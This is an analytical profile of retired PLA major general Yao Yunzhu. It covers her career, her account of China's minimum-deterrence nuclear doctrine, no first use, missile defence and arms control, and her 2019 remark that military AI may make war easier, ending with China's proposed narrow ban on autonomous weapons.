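# Yao Yunzhu on military AI, nuclear stability and US–China dialogue

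## Yao Yunzhu's career and the public record of her views

Yao Yunzhu (姚云竹) is a retired major general in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and a scholar of nuclear strategy. For about two decades she has explained Chinese defence policy in English to foreign officers, officials and academics. Most of her published work on strategy concerns nuclear weapons and American military affairs. She has also asked American defence secretaries questions in public, and in 2019 made a short remark on artificial intelligence. Her published biographies list no command of nuclear forces or post as a government negotiator, so foreign readers are unsure how much of what she says is China's position and how much is her own.

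### From army translator to nuclear analyst

Yao joined the PLA in 1970. The Washington Times (2007) gave her age as 52 in January 2007, so she was about fifteen or sixteen when she joined. The fullest outline of her career comes from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing where she now holds a post. CISS, Tsinghua University's *YAO Yunzhu* lists squad leader, staff officer, translator, instructor and researcher among her jobs. She then ran research divisions and later a research centre.

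Yao took a master's degree in English language and literature at the PLA Institute of Foreign Languages in Luoyang in 1988 and a doctorate in military science ten years later. She was a visiting scholar at the School of Oriental and African Studies (SOAS) in London in 1995–96 and at Harvard in 2009–10, and went to the United States in 1999 on an Eisenhower Fellowship, an exchange programme. Few Chinese officers of her generation could argue with Americans in English. The Washington Times placed her in a small group of fluent English speakers whom the usually secretive PLA used to deal with foreigners.

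She earned her doctorate at the Academy of Military Sciences (AMS), the PLA's research institution, and made her career there. AMS researchers hold military rank but work as scholars, on subjects such as strategy and foreign armed forces. In January 2007 Yao was a senior colonel, a rank the newspaper equated with an American one-star general, and directed the academy's Asia-Pacific Office. By September 2016 she was a major general and directed its Center on China-American Defense Relations, according to *YAO Yunzhu* (2016), a profile from a second university institute, IISS, Peking University. Little is public about the centre's work, but a former colleague's biography offers a clue. Lyu Jinghua, a retired colonel, was a research fellow at the AMS centre until 2016 and works on Chinese defence policy, contacts between the Chinese and US militaries, and cybersecurity, according to the Centre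 for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation.

Two years later, in *YAO Yunzhu* (2018), the Peking University institute described Yao as retired and as the centre's director emeritus. She therefore left active service between September 2016 and November 2018, but none of her biographies gives the date. She had sat in the National People's Congress, China's legislature, from 2003 to 2007, and was a member of the Communist Party's 17th Congress in 2007. Those seats are some evidence of her political standing, though neither was a job in defence planning.

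Yao wrote a book on American strategy, *Post-war American Deterrence: Theories and Policies*, and contributed chapters to two Chinese collections, one on Asia-Pacific security strategy and one on the strategic legacy of the twentieth century. *Yunzhu YAO*, a biography by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), also lists Taiwan, the maritime disputes in the South and East China Seas and the Korean Peninsula among her subjects. But deterrence recurs throughout her work, and her arguments are hard to follow without knowing its basic terms.

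### Deterrence and the fear of a disarming attack

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the likely consequences too severe. In nuclear deterrence, the consequence is retaliation. The threat depends on weapons surviving an enemy's first strike, so a small force that would survive a surprise attack deters more than a large one that the attack could wipe out. Strategists therefore care less about how many warheads a country has than about its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

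Suppose two rivals each keep ten missiles at a single base, and each knows where the other's base is. Whoever fires first destroys the other's whole force and suffers no retaliation, while whoever waits may lose everything. In a crisis, even if neither government wants a war, both have a reason to fire at once if each suspects that the other is about to fire and realises that the other suspects the same of it. Now suppose each side moves four missiles to submarines that the other cannot find. A surprise attack still destroys the base, but the side that was attacked can fire back with its remaining four missiles and may destroy four cities. Firing first no longer brings an advantage. Just as important, waiting is no longer suicidal, so a government that receives an alarm can check whether it is false.

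This calmer condition is called *strategic stability*, meaning that neither side has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. It can break down without any fighting. If one rival learns to track the other's submarines, the other will want more of them or will plan to fire earlier, and the first will see either move as threatening. In her papers on nuclear doctrine, Yao examines this problem from the perspective of the side with the smaller arsenal.

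### Her present posts and where she speaks

The second biography from CISS, Tsinghua University, *Yao Yunzhu*, lists her current roles as Academic Committee Member of CISS, "China Forum expert", senior advisor to the China Association of Military Sciences and director emeritus of the AMS centre. The Peking University institute's November 2025 profile, *YAO Yunzhu* (2025), also lists her as Senior Consultant to the Secretariat of the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference, as did its profile from a year earlier, *YAO Yunzhu* (2024).

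Neither CISS biography calls Yao a "senior fellow", though she is sometimes described that way. The 2016 profile called her a senior fellow of AMS, when she was still a serving officer. Nothing suggests that her posts changed in 2026. In August 2026, *Experts*, the list of people at CISS, Tsinghua University, still had an entry for a senior advisor at the China Association of Military Science, which is the title on her own page.

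CISS differs from AMS in that the people it lists are mostly professors, deans and heads of research institutes, and much of its work consists of meeting foreigners. It runs an annual People's Dialogue with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit. The committee describes the dialogue as an attempt to slow or reverse a "trust deficit" between the two countries. Lyu, Yao's former colleague at AMS, has also been a guest researcher at CISS. A university centre like this gives retired officers a way to talk to Americans when the PLA itself is not taking part.

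Such meetings are usually *Track II*, meaning unofficial talks between experts and former officials of two countries, who do not negotiate for their governments. In official talks, or Track I, the participants carry instructions and can commit the state. Because Track II participants cannot, they can try out ideas that a diplomat could not raise without seeming to make an offer, and either government can disown the result. "Track 1.5" talks fall between the two. Serving officials take part alongside scholars, but they do not negotiate.

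Asia's two big defence conferences both bring together officials and scholars. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank with the same initials as the Peking University institute, organises the Shangri-La Dialogue in Singapore, which dates from 2002. In 2026 it drew 44 countries and 54 ministerial-level delegates, according to MINDEF's *Singapore To Host 23rd Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), a notice from Singapore's defence ministry. Reuters reporters Kok and Torode (2026), in *Global tensions set to stalk Singapore's flagship defence summit*, called the dialogue a "free-wheeling informal gathering". China's leaders skipped it that year, as Walsh and Abbugao (2026) reported for the news agency AFP, and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was the headline speaker.

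China runs the Xiangshan Forum, whereas Chinese scholars who speak at the conference in Singapore are guests. The forum began in 2006 as a Track II meeting of think-tank scholars from a little over ten countries, and its organisers now class it as Track 1.5, with more than a hundred countries taking part, according to China Military Online's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum All Set on Schedule* (2026). Feng and Li (2026) reported in *Beijing Xiangshan Forum opens with calls for consensus, common security* that China's defence minister, Dong Jun, gave the opening speech in September 2026 to around 2,000 guests. Yao is close to the organisers. She advises the China Association for Military Science (its English name varies slightly from page to page), which was one of the two hosts of the forum's preparatory meeting in May, according to China Daily's *2026 Beijing Xiangshan Forum Navigator Meeting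 opens in Beijing* (2026).

### How far her words are official

Yao's 2007 remarks on weapons in space can be read in very different ways. On 11 January that year, a Chinese missile destroyed an ageing Chinese weather satellite. The Foreign Ministry did not confirm the test until 23 January. Two days later, at a World Economic Forum dinner in Davos, Yao said she wanted space to remain peaceful, "But personally, I'm pessimistic about it." She predicted that outer space would be "weaponized in our lifetime" and said that if there was going to be a space superpower, China would not be the only one.

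This was not quite the first comment on the test by a member of the Chinese military, although the Washington Times presented it that way. In *Rogue Warriors?*, an article on the affair, the PLA specialist James Mulvenon quotes Major General Peng Guangqian, also of AMS, telling a newspaper on 19 January that destroying a satellite was "just ordinary technology".

Mulvenon argues that Yao's words can be read as evidence of official thinking. He describes her as a well-known "barbarian handler" who often attended security conferences as an official PLA representative, with a "long and trusted track record of communicating official messages to foreign audiences". He also cites independent evidence from China's defence white papers. The 1998, 2000, 2002 and 2004 editions all opposed weapons in space, but the December 2006 edition, published weeks before the test, omitted the passage. He suggests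 that her pessimism at Davos possibly reflected a change of attitude in the PLA.

The white paper is the stronger half of that argument, because Mulvenon asserts the track record without giving an earlier case in which a message of hers turned out to be Beijing's. His own account also weakens his case a little. He thinks the twelve days of silence point to a breakdown in coordination, and a bureaucracy in that state is unlikely to have scripted a remark over dinner, although the ministry had settled on its position by the time she spoke. Yao kept policy and forecast apart. She restated China's wish for a ban and recalled the draft treaty outline that China and Russia had presented in Geneva in 2002, and she called only the prediction "personal". She could consistently want a treaty and expect it to fail. But a speaker would also say "personally" if her superiors wanted something said that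 they could later deny.

Andrew Chubb, then a doctoral candidate in Australia, took a more sceptical view of PLA scholars in an article in the July issue of *China Brief* by Mattis, Schwarck and colleagues (2013). He looked at the careers of the officers whom foreign newspapers quote as Chinese "hawks" and found that few had held anything like a senior command. They were academics, some with backgrounds in intelligence or political work, and several had official appointments as "external propaganda experts". One of the most famous was Luo Yuan, a retired major general who had spent most of his career at AMS. Chubb concluded that foreigners should read the hawks' remarks as propaganda, not as statements of intent or clues to a policy debate.

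In the second half of the argument, which the Jamestown Foundation (2013) published in August, Chubb tried to explain the propaganda's purpose. During the 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef, Luo publicly attacked his own government for backing down and urged it to send in the military. China ended up in control of the shoal without going to war. Chubb argued that the threatening talk had helped by making Chinese escalation look plausible, but conceded that many other factors contributed to Manila's decision.

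Chubb never mentions Yao, and she differs from the hawks he studies. They shouted, mostly in Chinese and on domestic television, whereas she speaks quietly to foreign specialists. But his account of the PLA's external propaganda fits her better than it fits them. The PLA set up an External Propaganda Bureau in 2006, after an investigation by the state news agency Xinhua found that Western reporting associated the army with words such as "closed" and "non-transparent". The stated purpose of the effort was to help foreigners understand Chinese policy and to weaken "China threat theories". A researcher who can explain Chinese doctrine calmly in English plainly serves that purpose, while Chubb has to explain how Luo's outbursts served it at all. This doesn't make what Yao says untrue or insincere, but it does mean she is likely to choose arguments that show China in a good light.

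A third possibility is that officers like these speak only for themselves. The Chinese scholar Wang Jisi complained in 2012 of "reckless statements, made with no official authorization", but the rules that Chubb describes leave limited room for them. Zhang Zhaozhong, a rear admiral and television commentator at the National Defense University, said that an interview with foreign media required approval from three propaganda offices. Luo closed his popular blogs in 2010 when new regulations banned PLA staff from online debate, and opened a microblog only in 2013, after the authorities had relaxed the ban for certain military scholars. By then Chubb was describing him as retired, so officers evidently remain subject to discipline after leaving the service. It seems fair to infer that the authorities can tolerate what Yao says in public, then or now. The public record does not show whether they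 asked her to say it.

Foreign analysts are increasingly tempted to read more into her than that. Kardon (2025), introducing a collection of essays on the Chinese Communist Party for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that access to Chinese scholars and officials is dwindling, and that candour is lacking when access is possible. As other sources become unavailable, the few Chinese strategists who still speak to foreigners in English carry more weight than their positions justify.

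A white paper or ministry statement is better evidence of Chinese policy than Yao's account of it, and the official text should prevail if the two differ. Her explanations of policy are more valuable, because official documents tend to state positions without arguing for them. Yao does argue for them in her papers, which are good evidence of how a well-placed Chinese strategist thinks the policy fits together, even if the leadership adopted it for other reasons. Her forecasts should be treated as her own unless independent evidence supports them, as the missing passage in the white paper did in 2007. The date of a statement also matters. At Davos she was a serving senior colonel who ran a research office, but she was a retired general when she made her 2019 remark on AI, and that remark does not commit Beijing to anything.

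## China's nuclear doctrine, missile defence and arms control in her account

Yao set out her account of Chinese nuclear policy mainly in two texts, both for American audiences. She wrote the first, "Chinese Nuclear Policy and the Future of Minimum Deterrence", for a Track II meeting in Honolulu in August 2005. Cossa, Lavoy and colleagues published it in *U.S.-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* (2006), alongside their report on the discussions. The second is a speech she gave in Omaha in 2009 at a symposium of US Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. A military journal printed it in Chinese as *China's Perspective on Nuclear Deterrence* (2009).

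In Omaha, Yao began by saying that she would use American terms to make Chinese policy easier to follow, so most of the labels below are hers, not the Chinese government's. For much of the Cold War, China rejected the idea of nuclear deterrence because the way Americans used the term made it sound like blackmail. Chinese military theorists took the idea up again only in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

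### Why a small force is enough

Yao's first premise, which she draws from China's history, is that nuclear weapons have one military use, to deter nuclear attack. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb so that others could not bully China, and Yao cites as examples American threats during the Korean War and the 1958 Taiwan crisis, and Soviet talk of a strike in 1969. The declared missions of the Second Artillery Force, the PLA branch that then controlled the land-based nuclear missiles, were to deter nuclear use against China and, if that failed, to strike back. She writes that Chinese strategists discuss how to prevent a nuclear war and how to retaliate in one, but never how to win one.

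Her second premise is that the threat of retaliation is enough on its own to deter an attack. She borrows a distinction from the American scholar Glenn Snyder. Deterrence by *denial* convinces an enemy that an attack will fail, for instance because the defender can destroy the attacking forces. It requires many accurate weapons, and more of them whenever the enemy's forces grow. Deterrence by *retaliation* convinces the enemy that even a successful attack will bring unacceptable losses. It targets cities, and the number of warheads needed depends on how much loss the enemy will bear, whatever the size of the enemy's arsenal. On this view, deterrence does not grow in proportion to a country's own arsenal. Yao quotes Deng Xiaoping telling foreign visitors in 1983 that anyone who destroyed China would "have to suffer some punishment at the same time".

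In Yao's account, *no first use*, a pledge never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict, follows from China's position as the weaker nuclear power. She applies this reasoning to Taiwan, the one place where she could imagine China and the United States fighting. She thinks China could not keep American ships and aircraft away by threatening them with nuclear weapons, because the United States could answer any Chinese nuclear use with something worse, and both sides know it. The pledge therefore gives up a threat that nobody would have believed, and the weaker side does better to keep the fight non-nuclear because the stronger side's advantage is in nuclear weapons. Shortly before the Honolulu meeting, a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, had implied that China might use nuclear weapons first over Taiwan. In a footnote, Yao dismissed his statement as "purely a personal view", and the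 other Chinese participants also repudiated it.

This is a good argument for a weak nuclear power, but it becomes less persuasive as the country grows stronger. If China could match the United States step by step, it would find first-use threats more credible than Yao did in 2005, and would need another reason to forgo them.

A second difficulty concerns Yao's claim that China would treat any nuclear strike on it, however small, as grounds for strategic retaliation. If the United States used one low-yield weapon against a Chinese naval base, destroying an American city in reply would invite the destruction of China, so an American president might gamble that China would hold back. American strategists developed theories of limited nuclear war and escalation control partly to deal with such dilemmas. Yao answers that Mao and Deng did not believe anyone could fight a nuclear war in a controlled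 way. They may have been right, but that doesn't make the threat to retaliate for a small strike more credible.

### Minimum deterrence and its neighbours

Yao calls the resulting posture *minimum deterrence*, in which a small force deters nuclear attack because it can survive one and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Several American scholars thought in the 1990s that China was moving towards *limited deterrence*, a war-fighting doctrine in which it would also use nuclear weapons to deter conventional war and to control escalation once fighting began. This doctrine requires weapons suited to military targets. Yao denied in both texts that China was adopting it.

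Minimum deterrence also differs from an *existential* deterrent, which relies on the mere existence of nuclear weapons. Even if a government had only a few bombs and no plan to deliver them, no enemy could be quite sure of escaping harm. Deng came close to this when he said of China's nuclear force that "It will do just to possess it." Yao asks for much more than possession. She requires a second-strike capability that would survive even an overwhelming attack. In April 2013, at a Carnegie Endowment conference in Washington, she named three requirements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Understanding China's Nuclear Arsenal* (2013) records them as survivability, the capacity to penetrate defences, and a deterrent threat.

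The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang reviewed the alternatives to her label in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros call the strategy "assured retaliation", while Li Bin thinks its purpose is to resist coercion and that "deterrence" is the wrong word. Yao herself finds "minimum" misleading because it sounds like a number, whereas Chinese strategists judge sufficiency by whether the force can survive and retaliate. But a minimum defined this way has no ceiling, because it rises as threats to the force grow.

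### Secrecy as a substitute for numbers

China has never published the size of its arsenal, and in Omaha Yao defended this secrecy. She said a country can deter an opponent by showing clearly that an attacker would lose more than it could gain, or by leaving the opponent so unsure of its likely losses that no plan of attack looks safe. The United States favours the first method and displays its strength. China relies on uncertainty more than any other nuclear power, and she thought this sensible for a country that has renounced first use and does not want to spend heavily on weapons it cannot use.

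An attacker that has found 20 Chinese missiles can strike with some confidence only if it knows that China has no more. Wu calls doubt about the total "first strike uncertainty" and adds that it deters only if it is large enough. Testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2012) supports this argument for China's early deterrent, which relied on vulnerable missiles in silos and caves. Chinese experts admitted in private that it depended on an enemy's doubt about destroying them all. But China then built mobile missiles that are much harder to find, so it has less need to hide how many it has.

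Yao's speech does not mention that secrecy may also lead uncertain opponents to prepare for the worst. One example is China's underground tunnels, which Yao cited in 2013 as part of the country's survival strategy. A few American observers argued that the tunnels might hold far more warheads than intelligence agencies had estimated. There was little evidence for this, but Congress ordered Strategic Command to report on how it could "neutralize" the tunnels with conventional and nuclear forces. Yao complained about that order two weeks after the conference.

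### Why a shield can look like a threat

Yao ranked American missile defence first among the pressures on Chinese policy. She noted in 2005 that American scholars could never understand why defending their own homeland should trouble anyone. She answered that missile defence becomes offensive if its purpose is to stop retaliation, the only strike that the victim of a first strike can still deliver.

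A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. A country has 20 warheads left after a first strike and fires them all. The side that struck first has 40 interceptors, each with an independent 50% chance of a hit, and sends two against each warhead. Each warhead has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of escaping both, so on average 20 × 0.25 = 5 get through. If the first strike had left only 10 warheads, that side could send four interceptors against each. The chance of escape would fall to 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and on average about 0.6 would get through. Halving the number of surviving warheads therefore cuts the average number that get through to an eighth, and raises the chance that none do from about 0.3% to about 52%.

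A defence too weak to stop a full-scale attack can therefore still be strong enough to stop the missiles that survive a successful first strike. Real interceptors are less reliable than in this example, since a decoy that fools one may fool them all, and only a reckless president would launch a war on a 52% chance. But Chinese planners also have to allow for future improvements in interceptors and in finding missiles before launch, including with AI. The obvious remedy is more warheads. If 60 survive, the same 40 interceptors destroy about 20, and the other 40 or so warheads get through.

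Yao also objected that a regional shield covering Taiwan might encourage the island to move towards independence, tie it more closely to the American military, and make the PLA's missiles less effective in an attack. The last objection, in effect that Taiwan would be harder to attack, has little to do with nuclear stability, and Washington has no reason to treat it as a problem to solve.

By 2010 she was discussing missile defence together with long-range conventional weapons that could hit Chinese nuclear forces without crossing the nuclear threshold. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), a study from the American research organisation CNA, found that recent Chinese authors had added cyber and space capabilities to the non-nuclear threats to a second strike. The current concern is Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile shield. In *国际军控正在经历“大变局”*, an article on upheaval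 in arms control, the Chinese arms control scholar Guo Xiaobing (郭晓兵) argued that the United States would be more likely to strike first if it came to trust the system to protect its territory. Yao had made the same argument 20 years earlier, when US missile defences were much smaller.

### The 2013 dispute over no first use

China's defence white paper of 16 April 2013 omitted the pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, which every earlier one, from 1998 to 2011, had contained. It endorsed nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack without ruling out other uses. Xi Jinping had also left the pledge out of a speech to the Second Artillery the previous December. In *Is China Changing Its Position on Nuclear Weapons?* (2013), James Acton, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, asked whether the white paper's omission was deliberate. He suspected China was signalling that it might use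 nuclear weapons first if the United States, backed by missile defences, seemed about to destroy them with conventional weapons.

Yao replied within a week in *China Will Not Change Its Nuclear Policy* (2013). She wrote that the white paper had a narrower theme than its predecessors and lacked the defence policy section where the no-first-use pledge usually appeared. She argued that its description of the Second Artillery's missions and alert levels was consistent with the pledge, and noted that President Hu Jintao had reaffirmed the pledge in Seoul in March 2012.

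Acton (2013), in *Debating China's No-First-Use Commitment*, disputed the first argument. The 2008 white paper had stated the pledge in its passage on the Second Artillery's mission, and the 2013 paper had a very similar passage without it, so a missing section could not explain the omission. He also objected that a country can name one permitted mission without renouncing all others. He and Yao also disagreed over a sentence that a Chinese diplomat delivered in Geneva that same week. In Yao's version China "adheres to" no first use, while in Acton's it "has adhered" to it, which he thought left the present position unclear. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the difference may lie only in the translation, and Acton conceded that China had used almost the same words in 2010 and 2012.

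Other specialists agreed with Yao's conclusion. Fravel (2013), in *China Has Not (Yet) Changed Its Position on Nuclear Weapons*, said Acton had misread the document, and Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists in effect said the same in *China Still Committed to No First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2013). Acton had the stronger argument about the text, but Yao's forecast has proved more accurate, at least on declared policy. Beijing restated its no-first-use pledge in a white paper on arms control in November 2025.

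She had also conceded that the speculation was not "conjured up without reason". Chinese commentators were calling for a change, which she attributed to missile defence and conventional strike. In her first version, she wrote that American conventional weapons able to hit China's arsenal could make the pledge "redundant". The version the Pacific Forum published a day later, also titled *China Will Not Change its Nuclear Policy* (2013), was more careful, tying the danger to declared American policy rather than capability. She wrote there that such strikes would "discredit" the pledge if Washington adopted them as official doctrine. She does not say in either version how China would respond if a conventional attack on its nuclear forces began, which was Acton's question.

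Yao took part in *The Case For No First Use* (2016), a panel the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Beijing, but the published summary does not record her remarks. Another speaker, the former disarmament ambassador Sha Zukang, later joined the debate Yao had mentioned in 2013. Zhou reported in *China should 'fine-tune' nuclear weapons policy amid US pressure, ex-diplomat says* that Sha called for a review of the no-first-use pledge in response to American military pressure.

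### An arsenal that no longer looks small

Yao's account faces its hardest test in the deserts of western China. For decades the country had only about twenty intercontinental missiles in silos. In August 2021 Tong Zhao (2021), a nuclear policy scholar at Carnegie, wrote that satellite images showed it was probably building more than 200 new ones, and analysts identified a third field by 2022. In 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, American intelligence believed that a third of the silos at the new bases held missiles. That September's military parade confirmed that China can deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air, as Rust (2025) noted in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*

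China's warhead numbers have risen too. Kramer (2015), in *China unlikely to change its no-first-use nuclear policy*, put the stockpile at about 250, and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (2024) put it at over 500. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at least 600 warheads for January 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon put the 2024 total in the low 600s and still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have several thousand.

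Yao allowed for some growth in China's arsenal. She wrote in 2005 that missile defence would make China recalculate how many warheads it needed, but that its nuclear policy would stay the same as long as the logic behind it did. A country committed to retaliation would build more warheads if more of them could be intercepted. But Yao had in mind "slight increases or decreases". She declined to guess whether sufficiency meant a two-digit or a three-digit number, and she called any excess a needless drain on the budget. A force heading for four digits is outside the range she discussed.

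How China operates the missiles may matter more than how many it has. Silos are fixed and the enemy knows where they are, but they can still help a retaliatory force if many stand empty, because an attacker must use warheads on all of them. Silos also suit launching on warning, before the incoming warheads land. The Pentagon's 2023 projection, which the 2024 study quotes, was that many of the new warheads would be "deployed at higher readiness levels". Launching on warning need not break the no-first-use pledge, since the enemy has already fired. But it would fit poorly with Yao's account of a China that strikes only after it has been hit. It would also leave leaders minutes to decide whether an alarm was real.

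Beijing has said very little about why it is expanding its nuclear forces. In 2022 the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, described China's nuclear development as "moderate and appropriate", The Washington Times (2022) reported. A year later, when the Pentagon counted three silo fields, China's defence ministry accused it of sensationalising "the nonexistent", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* (2025). The November 2025 white paper said that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security". It also blamed advances in missile defence for upsetting the balance between offence and defence, according to Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. Yao's papers supply reasoning that would link those two statements, but nobody outside the leadership can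 confirm that it led to the silos. American intelligence concluded in 2023 that Chinese leaders thought their forces insufficient and feared an American first strike, which is compatible with her account. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, wrote that outsiders do not know why China is modernising its nuclear forces.

Yao does not appear to have explained the build-up in public. The latest article on her author page at China-US Focus, which published her reply to Acton, is from April 2021, a few months before Zhao described the new silos.

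### Her terms for joining arms control

At the Carnegie conference in 2013, Yao said that the United States and Russia should complete "one or two rounds" of further cuts between themselves before multilateral talks, because they held more than 90% of the world's nuclear weapons. In return, she said, China would not seek superiority, and the smaller nuclear powers should promise not to engage in an arms race with the two large ones. She did not offer to disclose how many weapons China had, arguing that a small arsenal under a no-first-use pledge needed a "certain amount of opaqueness".

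She also wanted limits on more than warheads. In *A Chinese Perspective on the Nuclear Posture Review* (2010), she welcomed the Obama administration's talk of strategic stability with China as a sign that Washington accepted mutual deterrence. But she wrote that dialogue alone would not settle Chinese concerns over missile defence and conventional strike, and that China would look for "a willingness to limit capabilities". In her 2013 reply to Acton, she also sought a no-first-use agreement among all the nuclear powers and, in the longer term, a binding treaty to limit or prohibit nuclear use.

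The American objections start with China's secrecy. Participants in Honolulu warned Yao and her colleagues that the United States would be less willing to keep cutting its own stockpile without a clearer view of China's. Alexei Arbatov, a former Russian legislator on the 2013 panel, similarly said that China was the only state that could quickly build up to American and Russian levels, and he called on it to be more open about the size of its arsenal. Acton complained that China had repeatedly turned down invitations from the Bush and Obama administrations to hold sustained talks. Yao answered the worry about a build-up with a promise about intentions, which inspectors cannot verify. They could not verify a no-first-use treaty either, since a missile built for retaliation can also be fired first. American allies that rely on a nuclear umbrella would also object to such a treaty, and Yao has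 called for abandoning these umbrellas.

The Americans in Honolulu had given three reasons for feeling fairly relaxed about China: it had stayed out of an arms race, they did not fear a surprise attack from it, and its nuclear programmes were moving slowly. They said their view would change if these facts did. China's nuclear programmes are no longer moving slowly, and many in Washington would now dispute that it has stayed out of an arms race.

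Yao's opening condition, further American and Russian cuts, is now less likely to be met. The two countries never followed New START, their 2010 treaty limiting each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with another round of cuts. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no agreed ceiling on the two largest arsenals. China had long refused to join them in talks because its forces were so much smaller, as Savelyev (2020) explained in *China and Nuclear Arms Control*, and that gap is still wide. According to Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Chinese officials have since also asked that China and the United States stabilise their overall relationship before they take up nuclear issues. Jiang (2026), in *What is nuclear order?*, wrote in August that the Cold War system of treaties had ended for good and that nothing had yet replaced it. In his earlier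 paper he urged China and the United States to resume talks on strategic stability as soon as possible, without waiting for the cuts that Yao had put first.

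## Autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command

Yao's public record on artificial intelligence consists of one remark at the 2019 Xiangshan Forum in Beijing, which Kristin Huang quoted in the South China Morning Post article *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*. Yao said that AI had many uses in war, such as improving a weapon's precision or speeding up decisions. She added that replacing people with machines in combat might make war "more acceptable as it can prevent human casualties", but that it "also makes war easier".

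Huang paraphrased Yao as saying that AI was making conflicts more likely, which goes further than the quotation. Her sentence begins with "if", and making a war easier to start does not mean that one will start.

No other public statement by Yao on AI, autonomous weapons or rules for them has been found in English or Chinese. The lack of results in Chinese is weaker evidence that none exist, because many military journals and conference talks in China never reach the open web.

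### Whether machines make war easier

Spelled out, Yao's argument is that leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die, and that they will hesitate less because machines reduce those deaths for the side that sends them. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) make the same case in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They write that machine learning already allows weapons to replace soldiers in many battlefield roles, which reduces casualties for the side waging war and so makes war politically easier to wage.

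Casualties restrain some governments much more than others. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton took only days to set a date for leaving Somalia. Russia continued its invasion of Ukraine for years despite hundreds of thousands of casualties. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove less restraint on a government that can absorb such losses. Yao did not say how far casualties restrain China, but her argument applies to a Chinese attack on Taiwan as much as to an American war.

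Machines protect an attacker's soldiers best when a strong country fights a weak one. The crews who flew American drones over Pakistan ran almost no physical risk because they sat thousands of kilometres away. In Ukraine, where both armies have huge numbers of drones, drones have become one of the main causes of soldiers' deaths on both sides. Delegates at the 2019 forum also warned that AI was widening the technological gap between nations, which would make such lopsided wars more common.

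The best evidence for her conclusion comes from Libya. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue air operations there, including drone strikes, beyond the 60-day legal limit on hostilities that Congress has not authorised. It argued this partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties, so low risk helped to remove a legal limit on the use of force. But NATO also flew crewed aircraft over Libya, and in 1999 it had bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat, so rich countries could fight at little risk to their own people well before AI.

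A case from June 2019, a few months before Yao spoke, suggests the opposite. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found that much harder to say if a crew had died. Machines may therefore make it easier both to send forces into danger and to overlook their loss, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. According to CISS (2025), the Belgian ambassador to China, Bruno Angelet, told a panel it co-hosted in July 2025 that AI had not yet directly triggered more conflicts, although its use in intelligence and logistics might lower the political threshold for war.

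Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic than Yao. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, writing in a Peking University journal in 2020, argued that AI strengthens the great powers' conventional deterrence and so helps preserve a fragile balance between them. Cheap drones can sink an invasion fleet as well as support one, and an attacker who expects that may decide not to invade.

Precision can limit the harm such weapons do, as their defenders usually argue, but a person or machine still has to choose the right target. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul hit the car its operators meant to hit and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military had mistaken an aid worker for a militant. Precision also does little to address Yao's point about how readily wars begin. A government that can promise few civilian deaths as well as few military ones may find it even easier to win support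 for a war.

Her argument therefore applies best to limited strikes by a strong country on a weak one. It applies less to a war between the United States and China, where the danger of nuclear escalation would restrain both governments even if neither put soldiers at risk.

### The weapons China says it would ban

The drones in most of these cases were *remotely controlled*, meaning that a person at a distance chose the target and fired. An *automated* weapon reacts in a fixed way to a simple trigger, as a landmine does to pressure. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars it detects. It searches for its own targets and no person approves the attack, though some people would call it automated because its trigger is simple.

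Autonomy would extend the effect Yao described. A remotely controlled drone needs a crew and a radio link that the enemy can jam. If drones find their own targets, a few people can launch hundreds at once, and jamming will not stop them.

China's government has supported a ban, but a narrow one. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva, at talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper of July 2022, which CISS cites in a glossary of military AI terms, divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The unacceptable kind has five features:

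- it is lethal;
- it works without human control throughout its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, provided that they stay under human control and a person can suspend them at any time.

Critics object that hardly any weapon has all five features, and that China has offered to give up something it had no reason to build. The Harpy would fall outside the ban because it attacks only radars and does not learn in flight. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, and the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

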